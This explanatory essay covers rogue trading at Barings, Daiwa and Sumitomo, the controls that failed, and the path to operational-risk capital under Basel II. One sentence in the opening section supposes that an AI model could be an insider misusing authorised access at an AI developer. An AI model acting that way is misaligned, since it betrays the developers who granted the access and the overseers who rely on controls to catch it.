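# Rogue trading losses and the rise of operational risk regulation under Basel II

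## Bank capital and unmeasured risks before 1995

Operational risk is the risk of loss from inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems, or from external events. It includes payments to the wrong account, computer failures, fires and fraud by employees. It also includes rogue trading, in which an employee trades beyond their authority and hides it from the employer with false records. Banks have always suffered such losses, but for a long time their regulators had no separate capital rule for them. That changed after hidden trading losses caused the collapse of the British bank Barings in 1995. In 2004 the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors that agrees international standards, issued Basel II, which required banks to hold a specific amount of capital against operational risk. AI developers now also have reason to ask whether putting a figure on rare insider failures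 made banks any better at preventing them, since the insider who misuses authorised access at an AI developer may be an employee or an AI model.

### What capital does

A bank pays for its loans and securities mostly with money borrowed from depositors, other banks and investors. It owes this money in full even if the loans and securities lose value. The rest of its funding is capital, which comes mainly from shareholders, who have no right to repayment and so take the first losses. A bank that "holds" capital has lent or invested it along with the borrowed money, rather than setting it aside as cash.

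The table shows an invented bank, in millions of pounds. In the second column, the bank has sold government bonds to pay for a trading loss of 30; in the third, the loss was 70.

| | Before | After a loss of 30 | After a loss of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | 200 | 170 | 130 |
| Loans to other banks | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Home mortgages | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Loans to companies | 300 | 300 | 300 |
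| **Total assets** | 1,000 | 970 | 930 |
| Deposits and other debts | 950 | 950 | 950 |
| **Capital** | 50 | 20 | −20 |

The smaller loss costs the shareholders three-fifths of their money and the depositors nothing. After the larger one, the bank owes 950 and owns 930. The shareholders have lost everything, and the remaining 20 of the loss falls on depositors and other creditors unless a deposit insurer or the government pays. A good year's profit would have helped, because it absorbs losses before capital does. *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005), a guide to the Basel Committee's later formulas for credit risk, treats a bank as insolvent when a year's losses exceed its profit and capital combined.

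Banks have a reason to keep capital low, because holding less frees resources for profitable investment. Regulators set a minimum partly to protect creditors and partly because banks lend to one another, so one bank's failure can cause others to fail.

### The 1988 Accord

In 1988 the Committee's members were the central banks and supervisors of the Group of Ten industrial countries and Luxembourg. They met at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel, Switzerland. The Committee cannot make law, so its standards bind a country's banks only once that country adopts them. American regulators adopted the 1988 agreement in 1989, according to the web page *General Risk-Based Capital Rules*.

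Bankers usually call the Basel Committee's 1988 agreement, *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards*, the Basel Accord or Basel I. The Committee's members wanted to strengthen banks and to reduce the competitive inequality caused by different national rules. By the end of 1992 an international bank had to have capital equal to at least 8 per cent of its risk-weighted assets. At least half of this capital had to be shareholders' equity and published reserves. The rest could include weaker items, including some subordinated debt, which a failed bank repays only after its ordinary creditors.

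To find its risk-weighted assets, a bank multiplied each asset by one of five weights: 0, 10, 20, 50 or 100 per cent. Bonds of governments in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, generally had a weight of zero. Loans to OECD banks had 20 per cent, home mortgages 50 and loans to companies 100. For the bank in the table, before its loss, the sum is:

8% × (0 × 200 + 0.2 × 200 + 0.5 × 300 + 1 × 300) = 8% × 490 = 39.2

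With capital of 50, the bank has a ratio of 10.2 per cent and passes. The trading loss of 30 brings the ratio down to 4.1 per cent. The bank can still pay everyone it owes, but it has broken the rule and must find new capital or shrink.

The Committee admitted that the weights relied on "broad-brush judgements". A loan to the soundest company counted for as much as a loan to a struggling one. The 8 per cent requirement was not based on an estimate of likely losses. In *The Invention of Operational Risk*, the accounting professor Michael Power (2003) sees no rationale for it except that it roughly matched what banks already held, though Japanese banks tended to hold less.

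The weights measured credit risk, the risk that a borrower or trading partner fails to pay what it owes. They did not measure market risk, the risk of loss from changes in market prices such as interest rates, exchange rates and share prices. The Committee listed investment, interest rate, exchange rate and concentration risk as examples of other risks and left them to national supervisors for the time being. Its examples did not include fraud or processing errors. The Committee added a charge for market risk in 1996.

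Futures are contracts to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a later date. A footnote in the Accord let banks leave them out of the capital calculation where an exchange collected losses from its members every day. This made sense for credit risk, since a trading partner who settles up daily cannot build up much of a debt. But it also meant that a bank could double its futures position without needing more capital under the Accord, unless its national supervisor had added its own rule for market risk.

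In its 2001 consultation paper *Operational Risk*, the Basel Committee wrote that the buffer for credit risk "implicitly covers other risks", because the crude approach of 1988 had produced an overall cushion. Power remarks that one could argue this "perhaps only in hindsight". The 1988 text supports his suspicion, since in it the Committee told supervisors to take other risks into account themselves when they judged a bank's capital, and did not present the 8 per cent requirement as already covering them.

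The cushion was flawed because its size depended on a bank's loans rather than its exposure to fraud or error. Two banks with the same assets needed the same capital even if one of them let its traders keep their own books. The cushion also relied on crude measurement of credit risk, and the Basel Committee conceded in 2001 that closer measurement would leave less of a buffer for other risks.

### Expected loss, unexpected loss and the thousand-year loss

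An alternative is to calculate capital from the losses themselves, using terms borrowed from lending. Expected loss is the average loss over many years. Lenders treat it as a cost of doing business and cover it through interest and through provisions, which are deductions from profit for losses they think likely. Unexpected loss is the part of a bad year's loss above the average, and capital is meant to cover it. In 2001 the Committee gave credit card fraud as its example of an operational loss that banks can expect. Such fraud happens all the time, and banks deduct the losses from income as they occur.

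To decide how bad a year the capital should cover, supervisors pick a quantile. The 99.9 per cent quantile of a bank's yearly loss is the amount that the loss has only one chance in a thousand of exceeding. Suppose a computer simulates 10,000 possible years for the bank and ranks them by loss: about ten of them will lie above the quantile. If income or provisions already take care of the expected loss, then

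capital needed = 99.9% quantile of the yearly loss − expected loss

In explaining this standard for credit risk, the Basel Committee said that a bank's losses would exceed its capital on average once in a thousand years. This means a 0.1 per cent chance in any single year. Among a thousand such banks, one on average would lose all its capital each year, and a given bank has about a 3 per cent chance of doing so within 30 years. The Committee chose such a high level partly to allow for errors in the banks' own estimates.

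Two hypothetical sources of loss show why the average alone is a poor guide to risk. Suppose card thieves strike a bank about 10,000 times a year and take £100 each time. The expected annual loss is £1 million, and if the thefts are independent, the total hardly varies, with a 99.9 per cent quantile of about £1.03 million. Suppose the same bank's trading room also has a one in a hundred chance each year of losing £100 million on a hidden position. The expected annual loss is again £1 million, but the 99.9 per cent quantile is £100 million, twice the capital of the bank in the table. The trading room would have an 82 per cent chance of going twenty years without such a loss.

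### How a trade passes through a bank

Banks relied on internal control to stop losses of that second kind. Internal control is the set of checks inside a firm that prevent or reveal error and fraud. The Basel Committee's *Risk Management Guidelines for Derivatives* (1994) brought together the checks that major international banks then used in trading. Most of them depend on segregation of duties, which means that whoever makes a trade must not also settle, record or reconcile it. Traders work in the front office, while other staff process the trades in the back office and should report to managers outside the trading business.

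A trader might buy 100 futures contracts on a share index, each gaining or losing £10 for every point the index moves. As a first check, senior managers limit how much risk the trader may take, and only authorised staff can approve an exception. The bank then records the trade in its database with a number, date and time, which makes it harder to invent a trade afterwards or move a losing one into somebody else's account.

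The back office next confirms the trade by obtaining its terms from the other side, in this case the exchange, and comparing them with what the trader entered. A fictitious trade should fail this check because nobody outside the bank will confirm it. At settlement the parties hand over the cash or securities they owe, and the staff who release a payment can check it against a confirmed trade.

A buyer of futures does not pay the full price at the start but places a deposit, or margin, with the exchange, and has to pay in more when the price moves the wrong way. If the index falls by 50 points, the 100 contracts lose £50,000 and the exchange demands that sum in cash. This demand, known as a margin call, is based on the exchange's own figures, which the trader cannot alter. If the bank's records show only ten contracts, the call should have been for £5,000, and whoever approves the payment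 has good reason to ask about the other £45,000. The Basel Committee raised margin calls in 1994 mainly as a funding problem, since a bank might be unable to find the cash in time. For the history of rogue trading, they are at least as important as evidence of what a trader really holds.

A bank that deals actively should revalue its positions at current market prices at least once a day. The Committee wanted these prices to come from an independent source so that a trader could not hide a loss by quoting a favorable price. Staff independent of the traders also reconcile the front-office and back-office records of each trade, and the resulting positions and profits. Managers who supervise the trading but do no trading themselves should see the exposures and the profit or loss every day.

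Internal auditors, who process no trades, come last. They periodically test whether the earlier checks work: whether traders and control staff really are separate, whether traders keep within their limits, and whether reports to the board are reliable and on time. External auditors add an outside view. An audit may take place months after a trade, so it is better suited to finding weak controls than to catching a particular false entry.

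Confirmation, margin, revaluation and reconciliation all work by comparing two records kept by different people. A person who controls both records can make them agree.

### Fraud and error before 1995

Regulators knew about these dangers and considered them the responsibility of each bank's management. The BIS's *Risks in Computer and Telecommunication Systems* (1989), a note for supervisors, lists ways to defraud a bank through its computers, such as entering unauthorised transactions, or altering a program to skip the checks on chosen accounts or delete the record of particular deals. Its remedies are segregation of duties, reconciliation, regular independent tests, and insurance against fraud by employees, and it does not mention capital. Supervisors could check banks' controls by questionnaire, but more often inspectors or external auditors did this, and the note warns that inspectors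 might lack the staff and expertise to keep up with new systems.

By 1994 the Basel Committee was using the term "operations risk" for the danger of an unexpected loss caused by weak information systems or internal controls. It called such risks difficult to quantify and suggested that banks think through "what if" cases instead. Its three examples were a power loss, a doubling of the number of transactions, and a mistake in the software that prices collateral. None involved a dishonest trader, although several of the controls in the same guidelines would help to catch one. The Committee also stressed that capital requirements and other supervisory tools were not sufficient without sound risk management inside the bank.

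In practice, capital and control were partly linked. Internal control systems had been part of banking law since the 1980s, for instance in the British Banking Act of 1987. According to Power, supervisors traditionally demanded more than the minimum capital where they thought a bank's controls were weak, using their judgement in each case.

According to Power, banks first treated operational risk as a residual class of "other risks", left over after credit and market risk, and the internal auditors who handled much of it had low status. When supervisors interviewed about thirty large banks for the Basel Committee's *Operational Risk Management* (1998), many banks still defined operational risk as any risk that was neither market nor credit risk, and most had only recently begun to think of it as a separate category. Virtually all named internal controls and internal audit as their main protection.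 Few measured the risk regularly, and many had no historical data on their own operational losses.

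## What failed at Barings, Daiwa and Sumitomo, 1995 to 1996

Nick Leeson was general manager and head trader of Barings Futures Singapore, a small subsidiary of the London merchant bank Barings, and he also ran the back office that settled and recorded his trades. On 26 February 1995 the whole Barings group collapsed because of losses on futures and options that he had traded without permission.

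Two official inquiries followed. The Board of Banking Supervision published its *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* in July 1995. The Board advised the Bank of England, which then supervised British banks. Two accountants, Michael Lim and Nicky Tan, investigated the subsidiary for Singapore's finance ministry and reported that autumn.

Barings allowed Leeson to carry out orders for clients and other Barings companies, and to do a kind of arbitrage it called switching. Futures on the Nikkei 225, a Japanese share index, traded both in Osaka and on SIMEX, the Singapore futures exchange. When the two prices differed slightly, he was supposed to buy at the lower price on one exchange and sell the same amount at the higher price on the other. The positions would offset each other, so a fall in the index should have cost the bank almost nothing. Instead, he bet on the direction of the market,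 and he lost money almost from the start.

### Hiding a loss in the books

It takes three steps to conceal a loss of this kind. Suppose a trader loses £10 million on unauthorised futures. The trader first posts the loss to an account that managers do not watch. That account now has a deficit, which an auditor would notice at the end of the month, so the trader enters a false credit of the same size, perhaps a payment supposedly due from a client. In millions of pounds:

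| | Account that managers watch | Hidden account |
|---|---|---|
| True trading loss | 0 | −10 |
| False credit | 0 | +10 |
| **Balance on the reporting date** | 0 | 0 |

The last step is to find cash for the exchange's margin calls. If the deposit on the positions still open is £4 million, then

cash needed = loss so far + deposit on open positions = 10 + 4 = £14 million

A false entry does not supply cash, so the trader has to get it from somebody who believes it is for another purpose. The trader must also renew the false credit for every reporting date. Both the credit and the need for cash grow with the loss.

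### Account 88888

Leeson posted his losses to account 88888, an error account meant to hold mistaken trades until staff could correct them. The unsigned case study *Not Just One Man*, which draws on the Board's report, dates the account to July 1992. That same month Leeson had a systems consultant remove it from the daily reports sent to London.

He also used the account to create profits elsewhere. Exchange rules allowed a member to match a buyer and a seller among its own accounts, provided it first offered the trade to the floor. On 23 January 1995 account 88888 bought 3,000 Nikkei contracts in this way from account 92000, which held the official arbitrage positions of Barings' Japanese securities company. The price on the floor was 17,810. Leeson's staff then split the trade into several smaller ones in the settlement system and changed the prices, so that the average became 18,815.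 Each contract was worth ¥500 for every point of the index:

3,000 × ¥500 × (18,815 − 17,810) = ¥1,507.5 million

The arbitrage account gained nearly £10 million and account 88888 lost the same amount, so Barings as a whole gained nothing. Some of the altered trades moved money the other way, but the arbitrage account gained a net ¥2.2 billion over five altered trades between 20 and 26 January.

*Not Just One Man* gives the Board's figures for what Leeson reported and what he really made, here in millions of pounds:

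| | Reported profit | Actual result | Total loss so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 8.8 | −21 | 23 |
| 1994 | 28.5 | −185 | 208 |
| January and February 1995 | 18.6 | −619 | 827 |

The reported profits alone should have aroused suspicion. Arbitrage between two open exchanges carries little risk and any well-financed rival can copy it, so it rarely pays well for long. Yet at one point managers acknowledged that Leeson's arbitrage brought in over 60 per cent of the revenue of Barings' worldwide derivatives business, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995). The chairman, Peter Baring, told the Board that he had found the earnings "pleasantly surprising". Leeson's superiors proposed a bonus of $720,000 for 1994.

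Leeson created the false credits in several ways, which a London judge later described in a judgment on a lawsuit against the subsidiary's auditors. Maitland Chambers' *Barings Plc (In Liquidation) v Coopers & Lybrand (2003)* summarises the judgment. When a payment from London arrived on 1 October 1992, Leeson recorded it as received on 30 September, the last day of the quarter. In most months from February 1993, he had staff make a false entry at the month end and reverse it the next day.

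Leeson also sold options, which give the buyer the right to buy or sell at a fixed price by a later date. The seller receives a premium at once and may owe much more later. He credited the premiums to account 88888, which brought its balance up to zero at some reporting dates, including the end of 1993. The premiums did little to ease his cash shortage because, as the Singapore inspectors pointed out, SIMEX took a similar amount from the subsidiary as a deposit on the options.

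The options also made his position more dangerous. He had sold them in pairs that made money if the Nikkei stayed between roughly 19,000 and 20,000 and lost money if it moved far in either direction. The index began to fall after an earthquake struck Kobe on 17 January 1995. Account 88888 had held no net position in Nikkei futures before the earthquake. Leeson bought 10,814 contracts three days after it, and by 22 February the account held more than 60,000. These contracts lost money as the market fell. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia, a quarter of the gross losses came on a single day.

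### The money from London

At first Leeson paid the exchange with his customers' money. SIMEX rules required the subsidiary to collect more margin from customers than it had to deposit with the exchange, and he used the difference for these payments. By early 1994 this was no longer enough, and he began asking Barings' securities company in London for dollars that he did not link to any particular customer.

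Barings' London and Tokyo offices had sent its Singapore office $354 million by the end of 1994, and they sent another $835 million in the next eight weeks. The Singapore inspectors put the final loss at S$2.2 billion, of which other Barings companies had financed S$2.1 billion and creditor banks only S$100 million, according to Outlook India's *Lessons From Leeson* (1995). Barings' other offices sent about S$1 billion in the last three weeks.

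London paid the margin requests from Leeson's own office without reconciling them with SIMEX's margin calls, which he could not alter, or with the positions he reported. Staff could have calculated the correct margin with a standard computer program. They did notice that the requests looked odd. From November 1994 Leeson's office usually asked for a round sum, half for clients and half for Barings' own trading. The Board thought it "beyond all possibility" that the two amounts could be equal on most days. Tony Hawes, the group treasurer, distrusted the figures but blamed poor bookkeeping, and a settlements manager recalled jokes about sending somebody's mother out to run the department.

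Managers generally believed that much of the money was a loan to clients, which should itself have raised questions. In July 1995 the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Kenneth Clarke, presented the Board's findings to the House of Commons and said that Barings had apparently been lending clients more than £300 million against collateral of about £31 million (Hansard, 1995). The bank's credit committee never formally reviewed these loans. The Singapore subsidiary had only one outside client of its own.

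### Warnings in 1994 and 1995

Barings' internal auditors visited Singapore in July and August 1994. Before the trip, colleagues had told them that Leeson was too dominant in both trading and settlement, and that nobody could tell on whose behalf London was paying margin. In their report, the auditors criticised "an excessive concentration of powers" and recommended that Leeson stop supervising the back office, signing cheques, and signing off the reconciliations with SIMEX and with the bank. Simon Jones, a director of the subsidiary, assured them that this would happen immediately, but Leeson kept all four duties. The auditors also wanted an independent risk and compliance officer, but managers replied that there was not enough work for one.

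An early draft had more usefully proposed comparing SIMEX's margin calls with the sums that other Barings companies had sent. The Singapore inspectors found that the auditors dropped the proposal after Leeson called it unnecessary and cumbersome and a senior manager supported him. The auditors were reassured by their belief that the other companies did their own reconciliations, but none did.

The judge in the later lawsuit thought that Leeson's control of both the front and back offices added only minimally to the risk of unauthorised trading in 1992 and 1993. Heads of small brokers in Singapore commonly ran both. The arrangement was harder to defend by August 1994, because Barings' own auditors had warned of the danger in writing and the bank was sending Singapore far more money than a small broker would need.

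SIMEX also warned Barings. In September 1993 it wrote to Leeson's supervisors about 15 breaches of its rules and attached a trade ticket from account 88888. On 5 January 1995, according to The Independent, it asked about a $100 million discrepancy in the account's margin. On 11 January it wrote to the subsidiary about a shortfall of about $116 million and suspected that Barings was breaking the exchange's rules by financing a customer's margin. The letter stated that the account required a deposit of more than $342 million. Jones let Leeson draft the reply, and nobody sent a copy to the operational heads in London. The exchange wrote twice more that month. On 27 January the Bank for International Settlements also asked about Barings' positions, but managers were unconcerned because they believed that the positions in Osaka and Singapore offset each other.

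That same day the subsidiary's new auditors, Coopers & Lybrand, questioned Leeson about a gap of ¥7.778 billion, or about £50 million, between its ledger and SIMEX's statement. The gap was 3.3 times the subsidiary's own capital. Leeson had covered the deficit on account 88888 at the end of December with a false option trade, and he now explained the gap as money due from Spear, Leeds & Kellogg, an American securities firm. As proof he supplied forged confirmations and a copy of a bank statement showing a real deposit, which had come from another Barings account. One forged fax, supposedly from the American firm, carried the heading "Nick and Lisa" because Leeson had sent it from his home fax machine.

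Barings staff had given four different accounts of the item by the time the auditors cleared it on 3 February. Nobody had telephoned Spear, Leeds & Kellogg, although a settlements manager in London had offered to and was told not to. Confirming the trade with the firm, a routine check, would have ended the deception.

In early February Barings sent a settlements clerk, Tony Railton, to Singapore to improve the information reaching London. By 17 February Railton had found that the subsidiary could not account for ¥14 billion. Leeson put off a meeting until 23 February, left soon after it began and fled the country. Railton, Hawes and a regional manager searched the records that night and found account 88888 within 90 minutes.

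### The loss, the capital and the 25 per cent limit

Barings had recorded capital of about £350 million. The hidden loss at the end of 1994 was £208 million, about three-fifths of that capital and the same share as the smaller loss in the invented bank's table. The Reserve Bank of Australia thought the group might have survived if somebody had discovered the position then. Two months later the loss had reached £827 million, and closing the remaining positions brought it to £927 million, about 2.6 times the recorded capital. The timeline in The Independent's *Cover-up sealed the fate of Barings* gives a higher capital figure of £560 million, which would not have covered the loss either. The Dutch group ING bought Barings for £1.

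Banks normally had to notify the Bank of England before taking on an exposure of more than 25 per cent of their capital to any one party. For Barings, with capital of £350 million, the threshold was less than £90 million. This rule should have restricted how much Barings committed to the Osaka and Singapore exchanges, but in 1993 a Bank of England official gave the bank an "informal concession" from it. According to The Independent, the concession removed any limit on the share of its capital that Barings could commit to those exchanges.

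The Board called the concession an error of judgement. It also considered it unacceptable that the Bank of England took almost two years to settle the policy questions and reimpose the limit. According to Hansard, the Board "was unable to determine" whether this delay had contributed to the collapse. The Singapore inspectors were harsher, observing that even the inaccurate figures Barings submitted for the last quarter of 1994 showed a breach of the limit.

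The Board found a second lapse, in the decision to let Barings' bank and its securities company report as if they were one firm. At Barings this weakened control over the money going to Singapore, though it did not have to, and the Board thought the Bank of England had not analysed the decision rigorously enough.

### One trader or a cover-up

The British and Singapore investigators agreed on most of the facts. The Bank of England's *Annual Report under the Banking Act for 1995/96* (1996) lists the Board's three conclusions: unauthorised and concealed trading caused the losses, confusion among managers and a serious failure of controls kept Barings from noticing, and neither the external auditors nor the supervisors detected the true position. The South China Morning Post's *Barings management blamed for collapse* quotes the Singapore inspectors as blaming "institutional incompetence".

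The Board and the inspectors, Lim and Tan, disagreed about the missing ¥7.778 billion. The Board saw no evidence of a cover-up but thought the incident had needed much faster and firmer action. Lim and Tan concluded that Peter Norris, the chief executive of the investment bank, and James Bax, the regional manager, had played down the discrepancy and discouraged independent investigation of it. Both men denied this, and the inspectors wrote that they were "unable to accept their denials". The inspectors also thought that prompt action at any time until February 1995 could probably have saved the group, since losses at the end of January were only a quarter of what they became.

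Lim and Tan had better access than the Board. Legal obstacles kept the Board from formally interviewing the subsidiary's staff and from seeing all of its documents, and Leeson declined to cooperate. But Lim and Tan's account of Norris's motive was conjecture. He had taken over from a predecessor who presided over losses, and they supposed he would not have wanted a larger failure to come out. The independence of both inquiries was also open to question. The Governor of the Bank of England chaired the Board, although only its independent members judged the Bank's own conduct, and The Independent noted that the Singapore report never mentioned the country's central bank.

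Later court rulings support the finding of mismanagement and don't depend on there having been a conspiracy. In 1998 a High Court judge found three senior directors, none of them Norris or Bax, so incompetent that they were unfit to serve, according to The Independent. In the 2003 case the judge found that the subsidiary's earlier auditors, Deloitte & Touche, had been negligent in accepting the payment with the false date. But the judge held that this negligence no longer caused the losses by the end of April 1994, because Barings was then financing the fraud itself and should have investigated. The court cut the damages for the first four months of 1994 by 80 per cent to reflect fault on Barings' side, including Leeson's. Leeson pleaded guilty in Singapore to deceiving auditors and cheating the exchange, and went to prison.

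### Daiwa and Sumitomo

Toshihide Iguchi traded American government bonds at the New York branch of Daiwa, a large Japanese bank. He also controlled the branch's custody records, which listed the securities it held for itself and its customers. When he lost money, he sold some of these securities and left the sales out of the records. The sales raised cash, so unlike Leeson he did not have to ask head office for money, but he had to keep paying customers interest on bonds he had sold. Over about twelve years he lost $1.1 billion and falsified some 30,000 documents. An independent count of the securities could have revealed at any time that some were missing.

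American examiners noticed the weakness but did not detect the fraud. Between 1992 and 1994 they told Daiwa that Iguchi should not be responsible for both trading and the accounting for it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Banking & Finance* (1995). A Daiwa official confirmed in writing that the bank had separated the duties, but it had not. In 1993 managers admitted that during the previous year's examination they had moved traders to another office and disguised the trading room as a storage area. Even then the examiners did not check the custody records. Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, later acknowledged that the examiners had missed clues.

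In July 1995 Iguchi confessed in a letter to Daiwa's president. The bank filed a false financial report with American regulators on 31 July and told Japan's finance ministry about the losses on 8 August, but it did not tell the Americans until 18 September. Meanwhile, managers sold more securities to keep up the interest payments. In October the Federal Reserve (1995) ordered Daiwa not to move its New York trading to other American offices and to hire an outside monitor for its custody business. A month later American regulators ordered the bank to leave the country, and in 1996 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges and was fined $340 million. The trading loss itself did not threaten Daiwa's survival. The Independent put the bank's assets at £125 billion and contrasted its ability to absorb the loss with the collapse of the much smaller Barings.

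Sumitomo Corporation was a Japanese trading company rather than a bank, so bank capital rules did not apply to it. In June 1996 it announced that its chief copper trader, Yasuo Hamanaka, had lost $1.8 billion in unauthorised trades over about ten years, and it later raised the figure to $2.6 billion. Hamanaka had kept the trades off the company's books. A Tokyo court convicted him of fraud and forgery. Sumitomo, like Daiwa, was large enough to bear the loss.

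### Which checks capital could repair

| | Loss | Time hidden | Checks that failed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barings | £927 million | More than 2½ years | Segregation of duties; reconciliation of margin payments; action on the internal audit; confirmation of the false receivable | Collapse |
| Daiwa | $1.1 billion | About 12 years | Segregation of duties; independent count of securities; action on examiners' warnings; truthful reports to regulators | Survival, but expulsion from the United States |
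| Sumitomo | $2.6 billion | About 10 years | Complete records of trades; managers' review of the copper business | Survival |

More capital would not have fixed any of these checks. It could only have changed who bore the loss. Barings would still have been insolvent with twice its recorded capital. With three times as much, it could have absorbed the £927 million, but only if Leeson's positions had stopped growing where they did. They might well not have, because a richer bank could have met his requests for longer. The 25 per cent limit would also have allowed larger exposures as capital rose. Daiwa had ample resources, yet its trader went undiscovered for twelve years until he confessed.

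A capital requirement might still have helped indirectly if the Bank of England had raised it for as long as Leeson kept both jobs. British supervisors already asked for extra capital when they thought a bank's controls were weak. To do so at Barings, they would have needed to know what its auditors had found in August 1994. The Board urged the Bank of England to make more use of banks' internal audits only after the collapse.

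## How operational risk became a separate category, 1995 to 1999

Regulators of futures markets reacted quickly to the collapse of Barings and treated it mainly as a failure to share information. In May 1995 officials from 16 countries met at Windsor in England and issued a declaration, which forms part of *A Resolution Concerning Cross-Border Transactions* (1995) by IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators. The officials noted that a single regulator or exchange might not know about all the large positions of a firm that traded in several countries. They agreed to watch for such positions and to name contacts whom other regulators could reach at any hour. They also agreed to review how well their rules protected customers' money when a firm failed, but they proposed no change to capital requirements.

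Michael Foot, the Bank of England's new head of supervision, drew similar lessons in a March 1996 speech to derivatives dealers, *International regulatory co-operation post-Barings* (Foot, 1996). He said that pooling the information held by the exchanges where Barings traded would have revealed the problem earlier. Daiwa's home supervisor had been slow to tell the Americans what it knew. Foot wanted each financial group to have one lead regulator, and warned that a small overseas subsidiary with the wrong attitude to control could bring down a whole group.

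Later in 1996, regulators from 14 countries signed an agreement to share information, and 49 exchanges and clearing houses signed a separate one, according to American Banker's *Regulators of 14 Nations Sign Futures Data Pact*. Brooksley Born, who chaired the American futures regulator, cited Barings and Sumitomo in a statement as evidence that derivatives markets had become global (CFTC, 1996).

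The Independent reported that the Bank of England also began visiting investment banks jointly with the City's securities regulator. In July 1996, seventeen months after Barings collapsed, Foot wrote to City banks that many of them were still "blurring responsibilities" between the front and back offices (quoted in Phillips, 1996, *Smooth operators wage war on risk*).

### The market risk rule of 1996

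In January 1996 the Basel Committee amended the 1988 Accord to require banks to hold capital against market risk, rather than operational risk, by the end of 1997. A bank could calculate the amount with a standard method or, if its supervisor approved, its own model. The model had to estimate the loss that the bank's trading positions had only a 1 per cent chance of exceeding over ten trading days. The bank then had to hold at least three times this estimate, so a bank whose estimates averaged £10 million needed at least £30 million of capital.

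Supervisors could check such a model by backtesting, or comparing its forecasts with actual results. If a daily loss forecast has a 1 per cent chance of being exceeded, losses should exceed it on two or three of the roughly 250 trading days in a year. If losses exceeded it on ten days, the model probably underestimated the risk, and the multiplier went up.

Power sees the amendment as a shift in the style of regulation. Banks had complained that the 1988 requirements were arbitrary and ignored differences between them. The Committee let them calculate part of the requirement themselves and had supervisors check the result. Market risk was a sensible place to start, because banks' models were most advanced there and supervisors could test them rigorously.

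The amendment would have done little to guard against Leeson's losses. A model measures the positions in a bank's records, and Barings' managers thought that Leeson's positions offset each other. From those records, even a good model would have shown little risk and little need for capital. But the amendment set a precedent for letting banks use their own models, and the Committee went on to study whether they might do so for credit risk too.

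### What thirty banks told supervisors

In 1996 the Basel Committee set up a Risk Management Sub-group to write guidance on risk management and internal control. Its members interviewed about thirty major banks, and the Committee published a summary in September 1998.

The banks had no agreed definition of operational risk. Some defined it as every risk except market and credit risk, and others as losses from human or technical error. Many thought mainly of settlement and payment problems, business interruptions, and administrative or legal problems. Most included technology, but some put it in a separate category. The boundaries were hard to draw partly because one kind of failure can lead to another. A failed settlement, for instance, may expose the bank to a price change or the other party's default.

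Almost all the banks gave the main responsibility for operational risk to the head of the business where it arose, and many charged losses to that business. Only about half had a manager with formal responsibility for measuring and monitoring the risk. Many had recently begun asking businesses to assess their own controls, and these assessments supplied much of the banks' information about operational risk. To encourage honesty, at least two banks punished a business more heavily for a problem that auditors or supervisors discovered than for one it reported itself. This gives managers a good reason to admit mistakes, but it is much less likely to persuade a trader who is hiding a fraud and expects to go to prison either way. Several banks also stressed that internal auditors should check the assessments independently.

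To measure operational risk, a bank needed to know how likely a loss was and how large it might be. Banks could count transactions and errors, grade their audits and track how much a business's income varied, but there was little research on how these measures related to losses. A bank can calculate how a 10% fall in share prices would affect its portfolio, but it can't calculate the effect of a bad audit in the same way. Barings' auditors had criticised the Singapore office in August 1994, but managers in London could not have worked out from the criticism whether to expect a loss of £1 million or £800 million.

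Large losses were also so rare that a bank would need records from many other firms to estimate their frequency, and would then have to decide whether those firms were comparable. A few banks had started collecting data on their own losses, and some had built databases of losses at other firms. Some banks were much more willing than others to discuss the subject, and only a handful acknowledged large losses to the interviewers. Even the cost of a known failure was debatable, since investigating and correcting it often cost more than the direct loss.

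Most of the banks thought it too early for supervisors to prescribe how to measure the risk or set numerical limits on it, and preferred them to concentrate on the quality of management. William McDonough, who chaired the Committee and ran the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, gave no hint of a new requirement. He said the Committee would "continue monitoring developments", according to its press release *The Basle Committee releases paper on operational risk management* (1998). Christine Cumming, who co-chaired the Sub-group, added in the same release that many banks were concentrating on whether their computers would cope with the year 2000.

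### Internal control as the remedy

On the day it released the survey, the Committee also issued a set of principles for internal control, which owed much more to the scandals. The Committee's *Framework for the Evaluation of Internal Control Systems* (1998), a draft from January of that year, attributes the growing interest in controls "in part" to significant losses at several banks. The Committee thought effective controls could probably have prevented those losses.

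"Framework for Internal Control Systems in Banking Organisations", published by the Basel Committee in 1998, sorted the control failures behind bank losses into five groups: weak oversight by managers, poor risk assessment, missing checks, bad communication and ineffective audits. Barings had all five kinds of failure. The paper singled out the lack of segregation of duties as a major cause of losses.

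The draft contained fourteen principles, which the Committee cut to thirteen in the final version. Under the draft, senior managers should make sure that no employee has conflicting duties. Internal auditors should report directly to the board or its audit committee, as well as to senior management, and the board should hear of any serious weakness. If a bank's controls are inadequate, its supervisor should make it improve them immediately. One principle listed operational risk among eight risks that a bank should assess, but none included a capital requirement.

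In September 1998, the Committee's remedy for rogue trading relied on internal control alone. Roger Cole of the Federal Reserve, the Sub-group's other co-chair, said that effective controls would have avoided the problems at several major banks, according to the Basel Committee's *The Basle Committee Issues a Framework for Internal Control Systems in Banking Organisations* (1998). McDonough called the principles "the culmination of lessons learned from sometimes painful experiences". The BIS website still lists the Committee's *Framework for Internal Control Systems in Banking Organisations* (1998) as current but marks its survey as superseded.

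The remedy's weakness was that banks already knew most of it. The Committee had recommended segregation of duties in 1994, Barings' own auditors had done so a few weeks later, and Foot was still complaining about City banks in 1996. The principles would work only if somebody enforced them, and some of the banks in the survey hoped to do this by charging each business for the capital that its operational risk seemed to require. This would give its managers a reason to reduce the risk. A regulator could try the same thing on a whole bank, but only if it could find a charge that fell when controls improved.

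### The proposal of June 1999

In December 1998, less than three months after publishing the survey, the Committee set up a task force to reconsider the whole 1988 Accord. Claes Norgren, head of Sweden's financial supervisor, chaired the task force. The resulting proposals appeared in June 1999, and a Basel Committee press release titled *Consultative paper on a new capital adequacy framework* (1999) summarises them.

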